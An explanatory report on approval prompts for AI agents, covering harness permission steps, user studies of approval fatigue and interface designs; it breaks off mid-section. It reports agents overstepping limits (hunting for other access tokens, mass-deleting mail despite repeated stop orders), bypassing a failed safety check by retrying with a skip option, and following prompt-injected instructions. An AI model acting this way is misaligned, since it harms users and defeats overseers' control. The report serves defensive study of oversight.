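# Approval prompts as a security control for AI agents: what users see, what they understand, and when actions are logged

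## What is an approval prompt, and what is it meant to prevent?

An approval prompt is a message that asks a person to allow or deny an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. It might search a mailbox, edit a file, buy a ticket or run a command on the user's computer. These actions have effects outside the conversation, and the model sometimes picks the wrong one, so most makers of agents have a person decide before the agent acts. The prompt is usually a line or two of text and a few buttons. Whether it works as a security control depends mostly on the software behind it and on how the person responds.

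### One request, from proposal to log

Suppose a user types "Send Dana the March invoice." The model can only produce text, and separate software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model its tools, checks each request, shows approval prompts to the user and runs the tool calls. It reaches the mail account through a connector, which lets the agent read from or act in an outside service. The user set up the connector earlier and granted it an OAuth scope, a named set of rights that an application holds over an account at another service. Here the scope might cover reading all mail and sending new messages.

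Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which services offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the exchange, in which the harness requests a list of tools and receives a name, a description and a schema of accepted inputs for each one. The model then makes a tool call by selecting a tool and filling in the arguments, for instance `send_email` with Dana's address, a subject line, some text and an attached file. No mail has left the account yet, because the harness has not forwarded the call to the mail service. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that software can enforce permissions at this stage, before anything happens.

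What the harness does in the gap varies by product. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, documents six steps for its own harness:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that a developer supplies, can refuse the call.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to a person.
4. The session's permission mode, a general setting, may approve whole classes of action.
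5. Allow rules approve matching calls. They include standing permissions, rules such as "always allow" that settle later requests without a new prompt.
6. A call that is still unsettled goes to the user.

An organisation can also set a connector's tools to "ask", which stops allow rules from bypassing the prompt. Without that setting, a call that an earlier step approves never produces a prompt. A user may therefore see few prompts because the agent is cautious or just because the rules are permissive.

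If the decision to send the email is left to the user, a prompt appears. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command, which Anthropic reproduces in its documentation, contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and up to four answers. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and hand further review to a model, or refuse. A comparable prompt for the invoice email would show the recipient, the text and the attachment.

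If the user approves, the harness forwards the call, and the mail service sends the message and returns a result or an error. If the user refuses, the message is not sent. In Claude Code's main conversation, a refusal without a comment stops the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

The harness also logs the event. It can store an intent record before the tool runs, showing exactly what is about to happen and who approved it, and an outcome record afterwards, showing what happened. The MCP specification recommends that harnesses log tool use for audit, but does not specify when.

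### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

The prompt guards against three kinds of problems. One is an honest mistake, such as when the address book lists two people named Dana and the agent picks the wrong one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's.

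Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, whether or not anyone intended harm. For example, the agent sends Dana the invoice, then notices that an earlier one is unpaid and writes to her manager about it. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching the machine's settings for other access tokens it could use. Anthropic says this behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

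The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads divert it from the user's task. For example, while looking for the invoice, the agent opens a message from a stranger. The message contains an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address, and the agent proposes to do so.

These causes demand different things of the person at the prompt. Anyone who reads the address field can see that the email is going to the wrong Dana. To recognise overreach, the user has to compare the request with what they originally asked for, perhaps an hour earlier. In an injection, the attacker has every reason to make the request look ordinary. Anthropic adds a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, though the company wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. Its defence in every case is to block the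 action. Much of the appeal of a gate on actions is that it can stop a bad email without anyone first working out why the agent tried to send it.

### Preventive and detective controls

In security practice, a preventive control, such as an approval prompt, can stop an action before it happens, while a detective control, such as a log, reveals it afterwards. How far one can replace the other depends on whether someone can reverse the action. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits in the working folder without asking, which Anthropic recommends to users who prefer to review the changes later. That is sensible for files under version control, where a bad edit takes a few minutes to undo. It would work poorly for email, because the recipient might read the message before the user checks the log.

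### How common approval prompts are

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026, including coding assistants, agents that operate a computer, and enterprise platforms. They found approval prompts, which they call runtime approval, in 15 of the products. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, and 14 let someone write rules for its behaviour. None had either of two mechanisms that researchers have studied at length: labelling data by how far to trust it, and automatically checking each action against the user's original request.

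The products differ a lot in when they prompt the user for approval. At the time of the survey, whether Claude Code prompted the user depended by default on the action, while OpenAI's Codex let actions run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and prompted the user only when an action would reach outside it. The most common set of options was allow or deny, plus an option to remember the choice.

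Wang and colleagues found from public documentation that 15 vendors offer an approval prompt. They treat the convergence of so many independent products as a natural experiment in favour of human involvement, but the count does not support this because it does not measure how often the prompts appear or whether they have ever stopped anything. Vendors may also have settled on prompts because they are easy to build and move responsibility to the user. Practice has also shifted since April. On 14 August, most Claude Code plans began to start new sessions with an automated reviewer, a model that allows, blocks or escalates tool calls in place of a person, as the software developer and blogger Simon Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

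The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It uses "should" for this recommendation and reserves "must" for binding requirements. It leaves the form of interaction to each product.

### An instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Instead, it began deleting messages in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described the screenshot she posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from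 her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Windows Central reported that she lost hundreds of messages (*Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

Yue said the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. She said the condensed version no longer contained her instruction, and called it a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). This diagnosis is her own, and press accounts such as that of Krebs on Security (2026) draw on the same posts. Whether or not compaction was the cause, the software was not holding the delete commands until she answered. "Confirm before acting" was a sentence in the model's input,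 which the model could lose, misread or give less weight than something else.

Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, and instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the harness allows. Some products have written policies that rely on the model's own compliance, which Wang and colleagues call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Their survey lists OpenClaw among the products that offer runtime approval. So a product can offer runtime approval while a particular session runs without it, and a user who has typed an instruction to the model may not know that nothing enforces it.

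Yue's case also shows the difference between detection and prevention. She saw the deletions as they happened, but her messages to the agent did no more to stop it than her original instruction had. Discussing the incident at the Mobile World Congress a few days later, the researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that trace what an agent did and who is responsible. Such an audit would help to assign blame, but it would not have prevented the deletions.

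### What makes an approval work

Even when the harness blocks an action until the user approves it, the approval is only as reliable as the weakest step in the process. The prompt has to show the request accurately, the user has to understand it and actually judge it, and the harness has to run what the user approved and record it in time.

A truthful prompt shows the arguments the harness will send, not the agent's description of them. In Claude Code's sample prompt, "Run the test suite" is a description and `npm test` is the command that runs. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent data leaks, and requires harnesses to distrust a tool's notes about its own behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. However, Yan observes that no central authority checks whether MCP tools do what their names and descriptions suggest. A harness can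 accurately display a call to a tool named `save_draft` but cannot detect that the service behind it sends the draft.

Users may not understand a prompt even when it is accurate. `npm test` is clear to a programmer but opaque to most other people, and Yan argues that ordinary users have to judge consequences, such as spending, publishing or deleting, from technical names that do not describe them. Clicking a button also does not prove that the user considered the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, which is equally consistent with users carefully reviewing mostly harmless requests and with users no longer reading them.

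A mismatch between what the user approved and what runs is easy to overlook, because the call runs after the approval. If something changes a message's recipient after the user clicks, the user has not approved the message that is sent. In Claude Code, the harness can deny a call if a hook alters its input after the automated reviewer has checked it. The same logic applies to human approval, but comparing arguments is not always enough, because MCP tools can refer to things by a handle, an identifier for something stored on the server. A user might read draft 4417 and approve `send_draft` for it, and the harness might run exactly that call, even though the draft's text has changed in between. Binding the approval to the content as well as the identifier would prevent this.

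Timely recording matters when all the other safeguards have failed. If the harness writes its log only after the tool returns, a crash between sending an email to Dana and writing the log leaves the user with no record that the email was sent.

### What an approval cannot do

The user's answer to a prompt can't undo what the agent has already read. By the time the agent proposes the email, it has searched the mailbox and opened the invoice and perhaps a dozen other messages, and the harness has passed their text to the model. Reading seldom triggers a prompt. Claude Code, for example, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking in nearly all circumstances. Refusing to send the email keeps the contents from Dana, but the model already has them. If one of those messages contained an injected instruction, the instruction can remain in the session after the refusal and influence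 the next request. A refusal also blocks only one call, and agents try other routes. In another of Anthropic's cases, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

A prompt also does not limit what an action can reach once the user allows it. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch and when it must ask. The operating system controls what the agent can touch, with limits on files and networks that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Someone who approves `npm test` approves whatever the project's test script contains, which the prompt does not show. Claude Code's deny rules have a similar weakness. A rule against writing to a folder stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but a script the agent runs can still open files there directly.

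For the mail account, the equivalent limit is the OAuth scope. A connector without permission to send mail cannot send the bank statement to a stranger, whatever the user clicks, but it also cannot send Dana her invoice. If the user wants the agent to send the invoice, some other control has to allow or block each message.

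## How often do people catch a harmful request?

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which offers an automated reviewer as an alternative to approval prompts. In a controlled study it published on 7 August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions with an agent, allowing or refusing its requests. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

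Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them which behaviour mattered. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved. The vendor recorded each answer.

Anthropic also compared the two verdicts on each command. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

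| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the reviewer model missed (about 5%), so a system that required both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. They caught 15% of the commands the model blocked, which suggests that commands the model found hard to recognise were often hard for people too.

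Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and do not follow anyone over time. The length of the session probably caused the decline if the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, but Anthropic does not report how it was chosen. Otherwise, the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

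Testers who saw the dangerous command near the start of the session still approved it about 83% of the time, so fatigue can't explain most of the approvals. It can account for about 12 percentage points.

### How far the 13.6% carries

Testers probably caught fewer harmful requests because a bad approval in a prepared environment had no consequences for them. Research on browser warnings gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews earlier laboratory studies of certificate warnings, which browsers display when they cannot verify a website's identity. In a 2007 study, 53% of 57 participants clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

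In two of the laboratory studies, people clicked through Firefox's certificate warning 55% to 80% of the time. Akhawe and Felt measured a reworded version in ordinary browsing and found a rate of 33%. People therefore heeded the warning roughly 1.5 to 3.4 times as often outside the laboratory. Applying the same correction to Anthropic's testers is crude, but it would put their catch rate between 20% and 46%, still far below the reviewer's 89%.

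The unfamiliar code may also have made harmful requests harder to catch. A developer who knows that a particular database serves real customers will react to its name, while a tester in someone else's project has less information to judge by. People also say they adjust their effort to the stakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who described checking important work more closely and letting low-stakes output through.

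Other features of the study could have helped the testers catch more harmful requests than ordinary users would. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. They also answered prompts for only one session, while a daily user of a coding agent may have answered thousands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals at work can reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust in the agent.

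The planted command was also "clearly dangerous", which makes it easier to catch than most of the errors that approval prompts are supposed to stop, such as an otherwise normal email sent to the wrong Dana. But a single bad request among dozens of harmless ones is easy to miss because nobody is expecting it. Dangerous requests are probably even rarer in practice, so their rarity in the study is unlikely to have made the testers seem worse at catching them than they would be in real use.

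Using one command per tester also leaves it unclear whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Approval prompts would give real protection to careful people in the first case, but to nobody in the second. Planting several commands per tester would have shown which is true.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It published the study to explain why the automated reviewer would become the default a week later, and it says that longer uninterrupted runs let users get more work done. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which limits one kind of bias, but Anthropic commissioned the study and decided what to report. Its interest matters more for the reviewer's 89% than for the 13.6%, because the reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and clearly dangerous commands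 are likely to fit that description. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, compared with 11% of the planted commands in this study.

Anthropic also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the reviewer refused during the study. The comparison is incomplete without that figure, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's reviewer probably didn't do that, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls in the company's March test. It also isn't entirely clear who the testers were. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced, calls them developers. Someone who doesn't write shell commands for a living may have looked at the dangerous one without recognising it.

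Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The objection about artificial surroundings does not apply to this data, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so the gap is hard to interpret if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

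Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the article's main point about people and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". He also noted that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He asked for more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim about resistance to prompt injection.

The exact 13.6% figure should not be applied to other users and products. The finding that the reviewer catches more than people do is more likely to hold, because people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match it. However, the study measures how people typically respond to approval prompts, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice depends on people looking more carefully when they know a decision matters and don't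 have to make fifty others first, which is a reasonable assumption that the study did not test.

### Why a 97% approval rate does not settle the matter

Anthropic's August article also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The company thinks the newer figure suggests that many users approve by reflex. But careful users could also produce either figure, since Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

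The approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, so refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the most demanding users may have moved to other settings. Anthropic does not say which. Users can say no, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Testers in the controlled study who never read the prompts would have refused the planted command about as often as any other. Anthropic does not give the testers' refusal rate for ordinary commands, but if it was close to the 3% refusal rate in real use, then a 13.6% refusal rate for the planted command means that some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, the refusal rate for the planted command was about 5%, not much above the 3% expected if nobody was reading.

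Some users say that they don't look closely at approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September, and 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and connected services. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read prompts carefully. Neither sample represents users in general, and people may misjudge their own habits, but these answers give no reason to think that the testers were unusual.

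### Habituation, decision fatigue and automation bias

People in the industry tend to call all of this approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity named it as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. The term covers at least three different mechanisms, and a measure that helps against one may not help against another.

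Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. After forty harmless prompts, people give the forty-first less attention, particularly if it looks the same. The longest record of something like this with AI agents comes from code review, where a person decides whether to accept a finished change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest.

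Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because they argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This argument is weak because reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as attentive. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient overall but fits improving agents as well as it fits habituation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

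Decision fatigue is a decline in the quality of decisions after a person has made many of them. It can occur even when the prompts look different, and a break should help. Its clearest sign may be that some people stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, since these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Such reports cannot show how common the problem is, because people seldom report sessions that went well. But they do include users whom a test like Anthropic's leaves out, since everyone in that test still had prompts to answer.

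If a reviewer's attention is limited, each unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models such a reviewer and finds that safety is highest when the system sends the person only some of the risky actions. The reviewer is a mathematical assumption, so the model illustrates the argument but can't establish how many prompts are too many in practice.

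Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the biases that hinder oversight of agents. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on repetition, so a user who assumes the agent is competent can approve a bad command at the first prompt.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent has been compromised. The researchers, who have no connection to Anthropic, compromised an agent and had 303 participants use it for ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Of the participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, compared with 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted the work and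 required an acknowledgement. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the difference between the conditions is less certain than the finding that most people missed the problem. Li and colleagues attribute this finding mainly to absorption in the task, which left participants little attention for anything else. The study did not test approval prompts, because participants did not have to authorise a particular action.

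In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily found errors that made a test fail, but often missed errors when the tests passed. In those cases they remained highly confident, having run generic checks that could not have revealed the error. A dangerous request at an approval prompt is more like an error that passes the tests, because nothing has failed yet when the user has to decide.

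Habituation and decision fatigue could each explain the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. Giving testers a break without changing the prompt, or changing the prompt without a break, would help tell the two apart. Neither effect, developing within one session, explains why testers missed so much near the beginning. Those early misses may reflect automation bias or habits from other software, or testers may have missed harmful requests because they had nothing at stake or did not understand the command.

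Better-informed users do not seem to be much safer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants with technical expertise noticed slightly less than the others.

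### What earlier warnings showed

Long before AI agents existed, researchers found that people accepted dialogs without reading them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, varied the wording and layout of a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thought. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to click accept. If so, habituation can carry over between kinds of software, and new users of an agent may already be habituated when they see their first prompt.

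In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that Android then showed users before they installed an app, listing what the app could access. Of 24 people observed installing an app in a laboratory, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten did not know it existed. In a separate survey of 308 users, the share who looked was nearly the same, about 17%. Three of the ten who ignored the list volunteered that they used to read it. About 90% of apps triggered the warning, so its appearance was almost no indication of whether an app was risky. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail an occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

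Results like these encouraged a belief that users click through everything. Akhawe and Felt tested it on more than 25 million warnings that people met during normal browsing in May and June 2013. They recorded the share of warnings that users bypassed:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which users bypassed more than twice as often as Firefox's equivalent. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites, which Akhawe and Felt estimated could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap. They thought the warnings' appearance also contributed, since Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Firefox also saved an exception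 once the user had made it, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit, which may have taught its users to ignore it.

Adding clicks did not seem to help much. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make up their minds once and then click as many times as they have to. If so, adding a second "Are you sure?" to an approval prompt would probably do little to stop people from approving harmful requests.

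People seemed more likely to dismiss warnings they saw often. In Chrome, the most common certificate error was also the one users bypassed most often, 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates. About half of the decisions to bypass the common error were made within 1.7 seconds, against 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, though they could not tell from their data what any one user was thinking.

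The warnings that worked best were also nearly always right. Browsers warned of malware or phishing only when a site was on a list with a negligible rate of false alarms. Certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site was misconfigured, so ignoring them was frequently sensible. Most approval prompts for AI agents produce false alarms even more often, because they appear for certain types of action, such as running a shell command, and the action is usually fine. A clearer layout may help people recognise a dangerous request, but it has to overcome their expectation, learned from harmless requests, that the action is safe.

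## What does a person need to see to judge an action?

To judge an action, a person needs to know what it will do, but many approval prompts show only the command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 31 reports involved a prompt that did not show the user what would happen. In one, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`. Scripts with that name usually install software, and programmers run them often, so the request looked routine. But as with `npm test`, the prompt showed none of the code the command would run.

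The user would have had to open the script, because reading that prompt more carefully would not have helped. Other prompts show the whole effect of the action, but in a form that few people can read. In another of the study's examples, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt displayed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it did not, made the replacement and searched the file for the result.

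The 31 reports don't show how much damage clearer prompts would have prevented, because the study has no category for people who understood a prompt and approved it anyway. An experiment in the same paper better illustrates how little a command can reveal. It used 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code did the damage in ten of them. Codex asked the user first, but only for permission to run the command outside its sandbox, and the prompt gave no indication of the side effects.

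One remedy is to ask the user about a command's effects. An experimental file system lets a command run but holds back its changes until the user has reviewed a list of the affected files. It interrupts the user only when the command tries to reach something sensitive, and the prompt names the file, such as a key the user needs to log in to other machines. On 112 routine tasks, it averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code on its own. A script answered all the prompts, so the experiment didn't test whether people answer the more concrete question better. The method also works only where the software can hold changes back, which it can do with files but not with an email that has been sent.

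Even a command with an obvious effect can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes to a project, which is harmless if there are none. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic's August article reports that the company now gives its automated reviewer information about the state of the project and the visibility of the destination. The reviewer's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because of additions like these. A person answering an approval prompt needs these facts just as much, but the article describes giving them only to the model.

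### An innocuous request at the end of a forbidden task

Some requests look acceptable even when the prompt displays every argument. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains injected instructions and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

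Someone checking this request would probably look at the tool, the recipient and the attachment. The user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The prompt omits two things that together make the action wrong: the user's original restriction, and the earlier steps in which the agent selected the raw rows and wrote them into the file. Opening the attachment would also reveal the problem, but the request gives the user no particular reason to open it.

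Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, so highlighting the destination may be enough. Reviewers need some of the history to recognise a cumulative violation, but the complete history of a long task can be much longer than they want to read before deciding.

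Their answer is an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four principles:

1. Restate what the user asked for. The original restriction appears at the top in the user's exact words, so the reviewer does not have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action. A card lists the tool, the file and the recipient from a trusted record of the call, and the software checks again if any of them change after the review.
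3. State the combined consequence. One statement above the buttons connects the pending action to its history. In the invoice example, it explains that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would give it to the auditor.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the earlier steps on which the statement rests, and any gap in the record appears as a gap.

The reviewer still has to decide whether the action is a violation by comparing the stated consequence with the restriction, but this is much less work than reconstructing the consequence from a log.

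This design works best when the user has stated a restriction. Wang and colleagues point out that instructions such as "fix this bug" leave most limits unstated, and that an action can look relevant to the task while crossing one of those unstated limits. If the user had only asked the agent to "send the auditor what she needs", repeating that request at the top of the prompt would not have settled whether raw rows were acceptable. The consequence statement would still have helped, because the user could have read it and decided then.

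### What people approved with four different interfaces

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and made 12 decisions about an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the 960 decisions concerned requests that broke the user's restrictions. The unsafe approval rate is the share of those requests that people approved, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable requests they approved.

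| Interface | What it displayed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | The arguments, the user's restriction and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
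| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Comprehension is how accurately participants understood the request. Workload is a score from a standard questionnaire, where a higher number means a more demanding task.

Most of the improvement came from showing users more information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. The paper gives no margin of error for this difference, but if it is similar to the margin for the log and ledger comparison, about 12 points either way, the true effect is between roughly 10 and 35 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

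The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference in results comes from how the facts were arranged. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have made no difference to what people approved. The gain in comprehension is similarly uncertain. The clearest benefit is speed, since people decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

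The ledger doesn't seem to have lowered the unsafe approval rate simply by making people refuse everything. People with the ledger refused 44 more requests than people with the conventional prompt, and 37 of those additional refusals were correct. In the other seven, people wrongly refused legitimate requests. Any score of how well people tell good requests from bad ones has to include both the rate of unsafe approvals and the rate of wrong refusals.

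The ledger's larger drawback is that it took about twice as long per decision as the conventional prompt. Over a session with 50 prompts, users would spend roughly 28 minutes reading instead of 14, and those who already find prompts tiresome are unlikely to accept this for every command.

Model Context Protocol (2025) advises showing users a tool's inputs, which corresponds to the second row of the table. In the study, showing the inputs was associated with a drop in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%, a useful gain for seven extra seconds. Many of the unsafe requests that people still approved were cumulative violations, which the inputs alone could not reveal.

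These rates should not be read as forecasts for real products. People with the conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while the testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the planted commands. The volunteers' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, half the requests were unsafe, and reviewing them was the whole task. A person who sees one unsafe request in several hundred may stop reading the ledger as quickly as they stopped reading the shorter prompt. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies vary how often violations occur. They did not preregister their analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

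### Where the best interface did not help

People who used the ledger approved fewer unsafe requests than people who used the log, both in 12-step workflows (13 of 60, against 20 of 60) and for cumulative violations in general (22 of 80, against 29 of 80). But when the violation depended on a connection across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and they propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

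That may be right, though the numbers don't show that these cases were unusually hard. People with the log approved 23% of them, below their overall rate of 32.5%. With only 30 decisions in each group, a difference of several approvals could be due to chance. People with the ledger also approved 7 of the 40 local violations, where the evidence was in the request itself, so some bad approvals will remain however good the display is.

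### Who or what supplies the facts?

Every consequence statement in the user study was correct. In a real product, software has to work out the consequences, and the reviewer never sees any that it misses. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor behind the ledger without human participants.

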